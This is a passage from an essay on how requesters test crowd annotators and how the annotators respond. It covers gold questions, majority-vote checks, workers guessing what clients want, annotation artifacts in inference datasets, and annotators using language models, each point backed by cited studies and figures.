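A requester can meet all of these conditions for pictures of dogs. The last two conflict for sarcasm or hate speech, because many ordinary items are ambiguous and a gold question that resembled them would be ambiguous too. Rejecting someone over a debatable answer is unfair and invites complaints, so requesters give up the resemblance and use clear cases as gold questions.

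If gold questions cover only clear cases, contributors can learn a rule that fails on the others. Suppose that 90% of posts containing a certain slur are abusive, and that in the other 10% members of the targeted group are using it among friends. If every gold question containing the slur is plainly abusive, a contributor who labels all such posts "abusive" will get all of those gold questions right and label 90% of the posts correctly. A contributor who reads each post for context takes longer and can do no better on the gold questions. Someone who sees the correct answer after each gold question may also take this shortcut honestly, having concluded that posts containing the slur are always abusive.

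Several of the workers Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed described scanning tweets for particular words, though one of them then reread the tweet for context. Their accounts don't show that gold questions taught them to do this.

Some requesters use gold questions openly as training. For *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), 14 annotators labelled online comments about the July Uprising in Bangladesh, and about one item in 50 was a gold check. If an annotator's agreement fell below the required level, the researchers paused their work, retrained them on the relevant ambiguous cases and made them qualify again. This is a reasonable way to correct a misunderstanding, but it also teaches contributors who read a comment differently, perhaps for a good reason, to stop doing so.

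The choice of gold answers can also affect who gets to contribute. In a separate experiment by Hettiachchi and colleagues, 109 workers labelled tweets as misogynistic hate speech or not, and the researchers compared these labels with their own expert labels. Left-leaning workers matched the experts on 70% of tweets, right-leaning workers on 63% and centrists on 58%. A requester who used the expert labels as gold answers, with a pass mark of 65%, would probably have ended up with a more left-leaning pool of workers. The tweets included difficult cases, and the groups might have differed less on clearer ones.

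Workers who said they cared more about acting on their moral principles agreed with the experts less often (correlation −0.61). Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that workers had to suppress their own values to label accurately. A simpler explanation is that these workers labelled more tweets as hateful, while the experts had labelled 90 of the 140 as not hateful.

A contributor who matches the requester's judgement is reporting honestly, not gaming, if the requester has openly asked for that standard. OpenAI's researchers screened the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a flexible cutoff of 75%. They wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this *extension*, since the raters extend the designers'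 own judgement. Meta likewise tested applicants on "the alignment with our quality assessment criteria", according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), although those tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. Matching becomes a problem when the requester wants the contributor's own judgement but pays for a match, or when a developer later presents such ratings as the preferences of people in general.

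Gold questions also work only while contributors can't identify them. Checco and colleagues found that contributors can identify them by sharing information. But they also found that contributors who knew which questions were probably gold spent more time on those without neglecting the rest.

### Agreement checks

In an agreement check, the requester collects several labels for each item and may reject those that differ from the majority, so no known answers are needed. This can punish a person who notices something rare, as in the earlier example of coded insults, as well as a lot of ordinary disagreement.

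For *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a benchmark about what online shoppers want, three people answered each question and the majority answer became the label. On 44% of 56,000 questions, one person disagreed with the other two. If a requester had rejected every outvoted answer, the average approval rate would have been about 85%. Even a contributor of average skill would not qualify for other jobs that require 95% approval, so the only safe approach would be to predict what the other two will say.

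Some lone dissents are slips. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) discards items with only three labels for this reason, since one dissent may be a wrong click and two people are much less likely to slip on the same item. But wrong clicks can't explain much of the dissent. If each person slipped 1% of the time on questions they would otherwise all answer alike, about 3% of the questions would have a lone dissenter. To reach 44%, everyone would have to be wrong about 18% of the time. Hard questions, careless workers and questions with more than one good answer could all produce that much dissent.

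Sending disputed work back gives annotators a different incentive, which is to agree with each other. In *PsyGUARD* (2024), a project on detecting suicide risk in psychological counselling, three annotators labelled 27 batches of text. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. They returned the whole of any batch that scored below 0.6 for revision until it passed. Annotators could raise the score by finding real mistakes, but also by giving way to each other. Because the final score partly reflects their willingness to compromise, a requester who doesn't also keep the first score, which measures independent agreement, can't tell whether the labels improved.

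Filtering can remove disagreement even when no contributor changes their answer to match the others. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) dropped every item on which people's quality scores varied by more than a set amount. An item with two scores of 2 and two of 5 would have been dropped. The study also excluded two participants who had never marked anything as incorrect. They may have been careless, but a contributor who knew about that rule would have a reason to mark at least one thing as incorrect, whether or not it was.

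Requesters don't have to treat disagreement as poor work. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark about what people imply when they speak, sent a scenario to an expert when all three annotators chose different emotions, because the scenario itself might be ambiguous. But when two of the three agreed, it used their label, so a lone dissenter was outvoted as in an ordinary majority vote.

### Guessing what the client wants

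The clearest testimony about guessing comes from workers trying to guess the client's opinion rather than the majority's. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), by Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, draws on 24 interviews and on visits to labelling companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia in 2019. One job in Buenos Aires was to count and classify vehicles in video from a petrol station. The client had supplied no categories and was comparing several companies before awarding a contract. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," the quality analyst said. A reviewer recalled being certain of an interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it, and then concluding, "I had been wrong all along."

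The workers in Buenos Aires earned a steady wage, so their pay didn't depend on individual labels. The pressure came from the company's hope of winning the contract. A requester who replaces piece rates with salaries won't necessarily remove that pressure.

Many of the workers didn't seem to feel any conflict between the client's view and their own. In Sofia, annotators sorted photographs of faces by sex, age and seven ethnic labels. The researchers thought this was far from straightforward, but the man managing the job said it was easy and that nobody had asked him a question about it. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) similarly found that annotators rarely questioned the power of managers and clients over how they understood the data. Workers who sincerely adopt the client's categories aren't gaming anything, even if their labels look the same as those of workers who are.

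The Mechanical Turk workers interviewed by Hettiachchi and colleagues described behavior closer to gaming. One said "being subjective is a big no-no" because many requesters refuse to pay on subjective grounds. Another followed requesters' definitions of hate speech without always agreeing with them, and worried about rejection. Following a definition is honest work if the instructions ask for it, but it is gaming if the requester asks what the worker thinks and the worker gives the answer most likely to pass. The same worker admitted to sometimes putting personal values before the instructions: "Sometimes I get in trouble for it, but I think it's worth it."

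American workers at the larger data companies describe a similar uncertainty. In 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 of them and interviewed 15 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Only 14% said the standards for remaining in good standing were completely clear, and 36% called them very unclear. Some received no explanation when a reviewer rejected their work. About 31% had been suspended, most of them without pay. A former worker at Outlier, a platform for training AI models, called its projects subjective, "but they like to say it is objective."

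These percentages measure what workers reported, but the union recruited them through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. The report doesn't claim that workers guess the majority's answer, but it does show why they might. A contributor who doesn't know the standard, and can lose weeks of income by missing it, has good reason to look for the least surprising answer.

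In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) conclude that workers in insecure jobs put compliance with the requester above their honest subjective judgement to avoid financial penalties. The breadth of the review makes the pattern more credible, but it adds no new measurement of how many labels people change.

There is some experimental evidence that workers can predict the majority when asked. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju in which people labelled statements on controversial topics as neutral or opinionated. Their labels were more consistent when they were asked how most other workers would label each statement. This may be a sensible way to reduce the influence of strong personal opinions, which was the researchers' aim. But if a requester used this instruction and then reported the high agreement as evidence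 of quality, the agreement would partly measure how well workers know each other's views.

### The requesters' case

Requesters can reply that without tests they would pay for a lot of rubbish. Measurements support this, including the poor scores of workers with approval rates below 99%. *SessionIntentBench* also lists five workers excluded during screening for favouring one option too heavily. Each chose one option for 65% to 72% of their answers, in one case over more than 7,600 answers. Four favoured the first option and one the second, so unless they saw very different questions, they can't all have been answering carefully.

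Even this kind of carelessness is hard to define. *CEI* flagged annotators who gave the same emotion to more than 80% of their scenarios, but that test would have flagged none of the five excluded workers. A stricter limit would catch more such workers, but also some honest people whose items really did have similar answers.

Poor work also doesn't show that the worker was cheating. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that bad preference ratings commonly come from exhaustion or a lack of expertise. The founder of the company in Sofia told Miceli and colleagues that problems come less from laziness than from people interpreting the requirements differently. In the American survey, more than half of the workers with target times said the targets were often too short for accurate work, and only 13% said they were never given tasks they weren't trained for. A stricter test won't give these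 workers more time or knowledge, and may simply make them more cautious.

The requesters' measurements are good evidence that some testing is needed. But they come mostly from tasks with known answers, or from patterns so crude that hardly any honest contributor would produce them. They don't justify rejecting a considered answer because two other people disagreed with it. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) recommends comparing labels with known answers as well as with each other, partly because frequent disagreement may mean that a task has several valid answers. This requires known answers for at least some items, which are hard to get for much of the data used to train chatbots.

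### When a lone preference is an observation

Suppose five people compare two chatbot answers about a child's medicine. Four prefer the first, which is friendly and well organised. The fifth, a nurse, chooses the second because the first gives a dangerous dose. The nurse noticed a problem that the other four missed, but the vote looks like a minority preference. If the platform marks it as an error, the nurse loses money and may choose the friendlier answer next time.

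Something like this does seem to happen. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they were an expert in business, but a reviewer who wasn't had marked down their response. They also said managers would rather tell people to raise their averages with more good work than deal with an appeal. This is one person's account, and the reviewer may have been right. The report also describes a policy change at Google in late 2024. Raters who lacked the expertise to judge a specialised answer had previously passed it on to someone else, but the new policy encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. If several of these raters and one expert rate the same answer, the expert is more likely to be in the minority.

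Expertise can come from experience as well as from training. Munir and colleagues discuss a study of tweets by vulnerable people in Chicago, where community members flagged more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. The community members may have recognised threats that the students missed, or they may have been more cautious because they wanted to protect their neighbours. Either way, a majority vote with more students than community members would hide the difference.

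Conformity also changes how strong a preference a model learns. Developers commonly train a *reward model*, which scores chatbot answers, so that the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first answer to the second. If 60% of honest raters prefer the first answer, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If half of the minority choose the first answer only because it is the expected one, 80% appear to prefer it, and the gap rises to about 1.39. The reward model then learns a preference more than three times as strong as the one raters actually hold.

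Not every dissenting vote deserves this protection. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer such questions without a real opinion, or make one up on the spot from whatever cues are available. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, which suggests that unreliable ratings don't simply cancel out.

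It is also a reason to check consistency separately from agreement. The nurse would probably give the same answer a week later, while someone who clicked at random might not. A requester could tell them apart by asking each the same question twice, without counting how many others agreed with them.

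## Written examples that copy an approved pattern

A piece rate gives contributors who write sentences a reason to find a pattern that passes and keep using it, even though they have more freedom to vary their work than those who choose between labels. Suppose a contributor earns 10 cents for each accepted false statement about a photograph. A new statement takes a minute to think up and passes 90% of the time, earning the contributor $5.40 an hour. A true statement with "not" added takes 15 seconds to write and passes 98% of the time, earning $23.52 an hour.

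A reviewer who reads one sentence at a time has no reason to reject those containing "not", because each one really is false. The problem is visible only in the whole collection. If many of the false statements contain "not" and few of the true ones do, a model can score well by answering "false" whenever the word appears. This pattern is an *annotation artifact*, a trace of how people wrote the data that lets a model guess the label without doing the task.

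Contributors who use a template aren't always gaming the payment system. They may think that adding "not" is a good way to make a statement false, and the instructions may not ask for variety.

### Three sentences about one photograph

The best-studied artifacts come from *natural language inference*, the task of labeling how one sentence relates to another, called the *premise*. The sentence may follow from the premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) describes how crowd workers wrote the examples for SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs. Each worker read a photo's caption and wrote three new captions, one for each label.

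*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with the original caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

| The new caption had to be | What the worker wrote | Likely shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely true | "There are at least three people on a loading dock." | Count the people and leave out the details |
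| Possibly true | "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." | Add a motive that the caption doesn't mention |
| Definitely false | "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." | Insert "not" |

Thousands of other captions followed similar patterns. Definitely true captions tended to be short and often used general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". In 8.8% of them, every word came from the original caption, compared with 0.2% of the others. Possibly true captions were longer and often added an adjective or a reason. Definitely false captions used "nobody" and "no". They also used "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

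None of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction appeared in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that workers had several ways of writing quickly, which would make the patterns hard to spot by reading a sample.

### Guessing the label from half an example

A *partial-input test* checks whether a model can find the answer without something the task requires. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, using just words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly without the premise, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from fiction, letters and telephone calls, the corresponding scores were 53.9% and 35.4%.

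They then tested three leading models of the time, giving them both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples the simple classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. Artifacts probably explain much of that difference, but not necessarily all of it, because ambiguous and mislabelled examples are hard for any classifier.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on six. In some of the ten, crowd workers did not write the second sentence, which helps in judging whether paid writing was to blame. The table shows five of the ten.

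| Dataset | Source of the second sentence | Accuracy without the premise | Always choosing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Crowd workers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates filled in automatically | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | School science questions turned into statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Rules that altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |

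SNLI has the largest gap, which fits the idea that paid writers fall into patterns. But SPR's gap is about as large as MultiNLI's, so a dataset can have strong artifacts without any paid writers. The four datasets with no gap are only weak evidence that other construction methods avoid artifacts, because each had 10,000 examples or fewer and the classifier may have had too little data to learn their patterns.

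### Habits of individual writers

A few people often write most of a dataset. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one of the 84 contributors wrote 24% of the questions. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested whether models learn the habits of such contributors, using OpenBookQA, MultiNLI and CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday knowledge).

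Telling a model who had written each example raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. A writer's identity should help only if the writer's habits are related to the right answers. The model was also tested on recognising the busiest writers from their text. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five in CommonsenseQA, but less than 0.5 for those in MultiNLI.

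Geva and colleagues also tested the model on writers who weren't in its training data. For five small groups of OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of questions. The 23-point drop was measured on only about 44 questions, and results on the other two datasets were mixed. To check whether some writers wrote harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a busy writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's other questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that the model had lacked examples of the writer's work. Accuracy hardly changed in MultiNLI.

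People working on the same dataset presumably read much the same instructions, so the instructions can't easily explain why their sentences differ. The differences may come from templates that each person found profitable, or from their own writing style.

### Patterns that begin in the instructions

When most writers share a pattern, the instructions are a more plausible source. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared the sample questions in the instructions for 14 language benchmarks with the questions workers then wrote. On average, the most common word pattern in a benchmark's samples appeared in 73% of those samples and 61% of the workers' questions.

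One part of MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, asks how long events last. All three sample questions in its instructions used the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the questions workers wrote. In Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell who or what a phrase refers to, 36% of the sample questions asked for the name of a person or thing. Workers copied this pattern, and it made up about 59% of the dataset.

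The effect on a model depends on how completely a pattern dominates its training data. In DROP, a test of arithmetic about written passages, the usual pattern was "how many" followed by a word such as "yards" or "touchdowns". A model trained only on questions with this pattern scored 75.7 out of 100 on new questions that followed it and 31.8 on those that didn't. When trained on both kinds, the model did no worse on the unusual questions (78.9) than on the usual ones (76.0). Across seven datasets, including the unusual questions in training reduced the smaller models' average drop in score on such questions from 24.5% to 7.1%.

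Instructions also affect the explanations people write for their preference ratings. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators wrote an average of 215 characters when the guidelines asked for one or two sentences. The average was 483 characters in an earlier dataset without that limit.

### Instruction, preference and rubric data

Models are far better now than in 2018, but shortcuts in the data are still easy to find. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes models trained on the answer options of multiple-choice tests without the questions. They scored 87% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a filtered version of it. On MMMU Pro, which has ten options per question, they scored 51% without the question or the picture it referred to. The paper suggests that the growing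 use of language models to write the options may be making such shortcuts worse.

Partial-input tests are also harder to interpret now, because a capable model can sometimes work out the missing question. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example with four options: a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is about recycling and answer it properly. *BenchMarker* therefore has models guess the missing question and another model check the guess. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) likewise concludes that success on the options alone doesn't prove a dataset is flawed.

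The same caution applies to preference data. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) predicted which of two chatbot answers people had chosen in seven datasets, excluding questions with objectively correct answers. Adding the user's prompt to the predictor's input didn't improve its predictions. This may be because raters rewarded general features such as headings and bold text, which raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points in one dataset. It may also be because the answers already contained enough information about the prompt. For example, an answer that begins by discussing a trip to Rome for under $1,000 reveals most of what the user asked.

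A slight preference in people's choices can become a strong one in a model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a popular collection for training reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then had people and models choose between pairs of answers that differed mainly in one such feature. On jargon, the choices of reward models trained on the collection differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

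They disagreed much less about structure, roughly 15% of the time, so many people do seem to like lists. A pattern in preference data may reflect what people actually prefer, and removing it would then make the data less accurate. Where it doesn't, it probably harms users who need a short, specific answer and get a vague or technical one instead.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested what a model learns from instruction data when each subject has its own sentence structure. They trained OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in, was always written in the same grammatical pattern. The largest model answered correctly 94% of the time when a fact came in its usual pattern, and 40% when it came in another subject's pattern. It still scored 93% when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites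 but kept the usual pattern, so it was relying on grammar even where the meaning had changed.

Ordinary data is rarely that regular. Results were mixed with templates from FlanV2, a real collection of instructions. One OLMo-2 model's accuracy at judging the sentiment of short messages fell from 85% to 48% when the wording came from a different task, while Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on an inference task fell only from 84% to 81%. FlanV2's designers built its templates into the dataset, so these results are evidence of how templates affect models, not of why paid writers use them. Current leading models are much stronger than these and may be harder to mislead.

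Less is known about *rubrics*, the lists of criteria that developers use to grade a model's answers. The human-written rubrics in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) average 10.4 criteria for general requests and 18.0 for expert science problems, and all follow the same writing rules. A contributor who has to write about 18 criteria for every problem has a reason to reuse some, but no published work seems to measure how often this happens. A simple check would be to test whether a model can predict how many points a criterion is worth without seeing the problem.

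### Whether pay caused the repetition

Contributors gaming a piece rate would repeat themselves, but so would people who copied the instructions or wrote whatever came to mind first. The evidence for those other two explanations is stronger than the evidence for gaming.

Parmar and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate copying from habit. They asked graduate students to write questions from the MC-TACO and Quoref instructions, with and without the sample questions, and ten responded. The paper mentions no payment or acceptance test. The share of duration questions that used "how long" was 38% without the samples, presumably because it is the natural way to ask, and 68% with them. For Quoref, the share asking for a name rose from 8% to 32%. The paid workers' figures were higher, at 88% and about 59%. Piece rates may explain some of the remaining difference, but the workers were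 also different people, and ten students is a very small sample.

Copying also explains part of the wording in SNLI. Its instructions showed workers the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as a true alternative and puppies running "to catch a stick" as a possibly true one. Gururangan and colleagues think these examples primed workers to write "animals" and "outdoors" and to add purposes to the actions they described. But the sample false caption, in which the pets are on a couch, contains no negation, so workers who wrote "nobody" or "no" must have got the idea elsewhere.

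Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, found the same link between negation and contradiction under quite different working conditions. Their 19 annotators were professionals, and nobody checked the examples a second time to decide which to keep. When the annotators wrote in empty boxes, much as SNLI's workers had, their 8,500 examples had word patterns similar to MultiNLI's. When the boxes contained a copy of the premise to edit, the link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared.

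This doesn't fit well with the view that people take the fastest route to acceptance. Inserting "not" into an existing sentence is probably one of the fastest ways to make it false, yet the annotators did this less often than when they started from an empty text box. The comparison is imperfect because they received regular feedback that discouraged obvious patterns, and had received more of it by the time they reached the later versions of the task. The edited sentences had fewer artifacts, but models trained on them did no better on other language tasks than models trained on the ordinary sentences.

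The most direct test, *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection* (Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki, 2017), varied both the pay and the sample rewordings. Mechanical Turk workers earned 5 cents for each rewording of a sentence. Some could earn another 5 cents for matching someone else's rewording, some for writing one that nobody else had written, and some had no bonus. The researchers gave higher scores to rewordings that changed more of the original wording. The averages were 68 with the matching bonus, 69 with the novelty bonus and 66 with none, so the bonuses made no substantial difference.

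The average fell from 68 to 55 when the samples only replaced words instead of also rearranging the sentence. The share of rewordings that kept the original meaning rose from 74% to 90%, so a requester who checked only for correctness would have preferred the samples that produced less variety.

But the experiment was a weak test of how pay affects copying. Under all three pay rules, 99% of the rewordings differed from one another, so the novelty bonus rewarded people for what they were already doing, and hardly anyone earned the matching bonus. The score compared each rewording only with the original sentence, so it also would not have detected repetition across a worker's questions, such as starting each one with "What are the". Nobody worked for long either, since each person could take part only once and there were only 20 sentences to reword. The busiest contributor to MultiNLI wrote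 nearly 39,000 examples, which allows far more time to learn what gets accepted and to tire of inventing anything else.

Pay can change how varied contributions are when it rewards variety directly. In *Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses from the Crowd* (2014), 111 workers could either write a new description of a picture or vote for an existing one. Each picture ended up with an average of 7.8 descriptions when writing paid 20 cents and voting paid 4, but only one when the rates were reversed. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that people writing with AI help produced more varied text when rewarded for originality than for technical quality, although the effect was statistically significant in only one of its two studies. In both papers, participants knew from the start what would earn money, whereas someone writing captions at a piece rate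 has to find out which patterns pass. An experiment on how they do that would need to follow the same people through hundreds of sentences.

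## Contributors who hand the work to a language model

A template saves time on one kind of sentence, but a language model can write nearly any kind in seconds. Its captions, critiques of chatbot answers and lists of grading criteria usually read well enough to pass a quick review. A person still needs as much time as before to read the item and decide what to think of it.

Suppose a contributor earns $5 for comparing two chatbot answers about tax and explaining which is better, and the contributor's time is again worth 20 cents a minute. Checking the answers takes ten minutes and writing the explanation takes five. These figures are invented.

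| What the contributor does | Minutes | Chance of passing | Pay per hour | Value of one item (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the answers and writes the explanation | 15 | 90% | $18.00 | $1.50 |
| Skips the checking and makes up an explanation | 5 | 25% | $15.00 | $0.25 |
| Checks the answers and has a model write the explanation | 11 | 95% | $25.91 | $2.55 |
| Has a model do everything | 2 | 85% | $127.50 | $3.85 |

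A reviewer can usually tell when a contributor has written an explanation on their own without reading the answers. If a language model writes it instead, the explanation mentions plausible tax rules and the reviewer accepts it. Reviewers could once treat a long, fluent explanation as a rough sign of thought, but it is now much less reliable. A contributor who checks the answers and uses the model only to write up their reasons still gives an honest report, though they may be breaking the requester's rules.

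Raising the piece rate hardly helps. Honest work passes slightly more often than the model's, but the rate would have to exceed $52 an item before the higher pass rate made up for the 13 minutes saved by using the model. The threat of dismissal is more promising. Handing over the work gains the contributor $2.35 an item, so if dismissal would cost them $500 in future earnings, a one-in-200 chance of getting caught on each item is enough to deter them. People on short projects, like the one that ended for Katya after two days, have little to lose. With only $20 of work left, the chance would have to be nearly 12%.

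### Dismissals on OpenAI's projects

Firms have dismissed contributors for handing their work to a language model. In September, the news site 404 Media published *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which drew on internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors who worked on OpenAI's projects.

According to one of the documents, these projects can have more than 10,000 contractors. The documents forbid contractors to use AI in their work. Reviewers, who are also contractors and whose job includes catching AI use, may not use it either, even to translate or correct their grammar. They may not check suspicious work with GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, or any similar tool, because "They are not reliable." They are supposed to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and not to tell contractors why they suspect AI, since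 that would make it easier to hide. This secrecy makes sense against people who would adapt, but it also prevents honest contributors from responding to the specific reasons they were suspected.

Two of the three contractors said that people have lost their jobs for using language models, and one said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught." One admitted to using AI because they "needed a little boost", and showed Cox what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. These accounts don't establish how common the practice is, because "tons" among thousands could mean 1% or 20%, and it leaves out everyone who wasn't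 caught.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said that when rating models' answers they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst one. Choosing at random is ordinary gaming, since it earns the same money for no work, but deliberately picking the worst answer takes more effort and is sabotage. This is one person's account, and they doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of raters. A reviewer who looks for AI-style prose would catch neither behaviour, because these ratings involve no writing.

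### How many contributors use AI

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate in June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries they collected on Mechanical Turk were AI-written. They paid workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words, and obtained 46 distinct summaries from 44 people. They then trained a classifier on human summaries from an older study and on summaries they had generated with ChatGPT. The range comes from the 15 summaries that the classifier gave at least a 98% probability of being AI-written and the 21 that it gave at least a 50% probability.

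The researchers also logged keystrokes, which showed that five summaries involved no pasting. The classifier labelled all five as human, which is reassuring. But the sample was tiny, and sampling error widens the range to 20% to 61%. Summarising is also an unusually easy task to hand to a language model.

A follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), tested whether requesters could prevent AI use. The researchers gave the same task to 720 people on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. With no restrictions, the estimated share of AI use was 27.6%. Asking people directly not to use AI lowered it to 24.0%. When the researchers also blocked copying and pasting, or showed the abstract as an image, it fell to about 16%. Asking people to summarise "in your own words" made little difference.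 The strictest checks, which looked for impossibly fast work and pasted traces of ChatGPT's interface, caught 31 people, only 11 of whom admitted afterwards to using AI.

Later estimates vary widely. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave 250 people a five-minute survey about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They suspected AI use when someone copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer into every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98%, so filtering by approval rate did almost nothing to keep out suspected AI use on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

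None of these studies could be certain who had used AI. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, partly addressed this by including four surveys from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each answer was AI-written. On average it flagged 6.2% of the answers from 2021, presumably all wrongly, and 30.6% of those from three surveys in 2023 and 2024. They also generated their own AI answers and looked for close matches in the surveys. At the strictest setting, only 2.1% of the later answers matched. The true share was probably much higher, because this method misses anyone who rewords the model's answer or prompts it differently.

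*AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a study in which Janet Xu of Stanford and two colleagues surveyed about 800 Prolific users on their use of language models. Nearly a third said they had used one in some of their survey work, but less than 10% said they did so very frequently. Those who never did often gave moral reasons, such as that it would be cheating. They seem to value honesty for its own sake, and in the tax example they would have to value it at more than $2.35 an item to resist cheating.

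Counts of copying and pasting probably overstate how many contributors use a language model, because people copy text for many other reasons. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of participants in a pilot on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. In the main study, which blocked pasting and added checks for bots, 4.7% tried to do so. Rilla and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration.

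Software agents that fill in a whole survey by themselves appear to be much rarer than people who paste in a chatbot's answer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 16% of the responses from Mechanical Turk appeared to come from chatbots. Phelim Bradley, the chief executive of Prolific, writes that the rate was 1% or less on the other platforms. Prolific's own staff ran the study and the company has an obvious interest in that result, although an outside specialist called the work rigorous. Some agents also refuse such jobs. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tried Claude's browser agent 30 times on a survey that asked for answers without AI, and it declined every time.

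Requesters often don't notice AI use, or don't know what to do about it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they believed were AI-written. More than half of those 44 excluded such answers, but six kept them without any special treatment. (Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey about AI use.)

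Nearly all these figures come from surveys and summaries. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the professionals who write and review training data for AI companies. They earn more and may have more to lose, but their tasks take hours, so a model can save them far more time.

### What detectors miss

The distrust of detectors in the reviewers' instructions is justified. In 2023, GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had generated with ChatGPT. Their own classifier was at least 97% accurate in tests, but it was trained and tested on the same task and the same language model. Using a newer or larger model doesn't necessarily improve detection. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 as a detector, it wrongly flagged more than 40% of the answers from 2021.

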